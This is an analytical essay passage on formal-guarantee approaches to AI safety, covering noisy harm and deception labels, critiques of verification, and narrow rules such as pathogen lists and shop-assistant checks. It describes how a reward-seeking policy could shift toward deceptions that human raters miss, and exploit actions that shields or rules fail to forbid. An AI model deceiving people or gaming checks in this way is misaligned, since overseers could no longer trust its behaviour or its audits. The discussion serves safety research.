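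Harm is a vague predicate, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, and people dispute whether it occurred in edge cases. Whether an act counts as harm also depends on the baseline. A doctor who amputates a leg to save a life leaves the patient worse off than before the illness but better off than without the operation. Consent depends on how much the person understood and how free they were to refuse, and both come in degrees. A patient who signs a form without reading it has consented for some purposes but not for others. Deception depends on beliefs and intentions that an annotator can't observe.

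Human raters also mislabel the deceptions that fool them. Suppose a model sends 100 deceptive messages and raters notice 60. The other 40 enter the training data labelled as honest. A detector that learns to agree perfectly with the raters will score 100% on a test set they labelled, but it will miss 40% of the deceptions. Because the missed deceptions are the ones that work on people, a policy that earns reward from deceiving will shift towards them once a shield blocks the rest. A larger test set would not reveal the problem, because raters would mislabel the same kinds of messages.

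For harm and consent, labels from a panel of raters measure what that panel thinks. If a second, equally reasonable panel would label 10% of the cases differently, a detector that matches the first panel perfectly has a 10% error rate by the second panel's labels. A statistical guarantee, such as conformal prediction provides, would then cover agreement with the first panel. That may be good enough for some purposes, as long as nobody describes it as a guarantee against harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention using several specifications at once. Blocking everything that any of them forbids makes the system more cautious, but if three specifications each independently flag 10% of harmless messages, the system blocks about 27% of them.

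Structured rules have one advantage when labels are scarce. Han and colleagues, whose method learns facts from violations, write that the forbidden moves in their puzzles could also be unethical actions. In one experiment, they trained their method and a cost-based one on a single illegal move. Both became less likely to repeat it, but theirs also became less likely to make three related moves, because the rules connect them. This would be valuable for ethics, but a mistaken label would spread in the same way, which isn't a problem in puzzles with exact rules.

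### Critics and defenders of formal guarantees

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the three-part scheme does not solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world well enough. He would rather people work on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and dealing with it directly.

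Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal methods for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of claims about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson points out that formal verification relies on complete sets of rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even if they did, software would struggle to get sufficiently accurate data about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the position paper, describes these two critiques as the most substantive.

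The position paper had already answered part of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. An AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

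The third answer is the best. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but other people can inspect it where it is now, and threat modelling also depends on somebody's beliefs about what could happen. The second answer shows that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside another neural network, but not that people could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for human behaviour. None of the three answers helps with value terms, because even a perfect prediction of what a patient will do, say and feel does not settle whether the patient consented.

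No single method can prove every program safe, but engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day. Some critics therefore go too far when they argue from computability theory that nobody can prove a superintelligent system safe, because it could run any program and nobody can prove arbitrary programs safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, argues that the same reasoning would seem to make all programs unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is quite predictable.

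### The case for narrow rules

Alongside their long-term programme, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend some modest projects, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one location or for a limited time. Rules like these largely avoid the second and third premises. A DNA sequence is already a string of symbols, so the synthesiser can compare it with a list and needs no trained extractor. The first premise is the main one that still applies, because a new pathogen won't be on the list. This gap is serious, but biologists can discuss it openly and extend the list.

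Such rules can also be satisfied completely, which is usually not true of rewards. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of a system's specification to relieve optimisation pressure. Once a synthesiser makes nothing on the list, it can't comply any better, so nothing pushes it to distort the meaning of compliance. But if a policy with its own reward operates behind the rule, it is still pushed towards any high-reward actions that the rule fails to forbid.

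Engineers can sometimes write a narrow rule for a whole system even when nobody can specify its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, where engineers can define safe behaviour but can't formally define correct object recognition. Such a rule makes it easier to judge afterwards whether the car broke it, but is less useful to a shield, which needs information about a pedestrian before the collision.

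The same approach can cover parts of honesty. A shop could require that its assistant never quotes a price other than the one in the database, never reports a refund without a matching payment record, and never alters its own logs. A program can check each rule against records that the assistant has no permission to change, and the layer can make violations impossible as long as those records are right. But an assistant could follow all three rules and still mislead a customer about whether a product is worth buying. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for a complex value may match it well in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

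The names of such rules matter. Marconato and colleagues observe that people tend to assume a symbol's name matches its meaning, because in ordinary logic programming it does. If the shop's engineers name their three checks "honest", a manager who reads the audit log will conclude that the assistant was honest in every conversation, which the checks don't establish. Naming one of them "price matches database" would be more accurate because it describes what that check tests.
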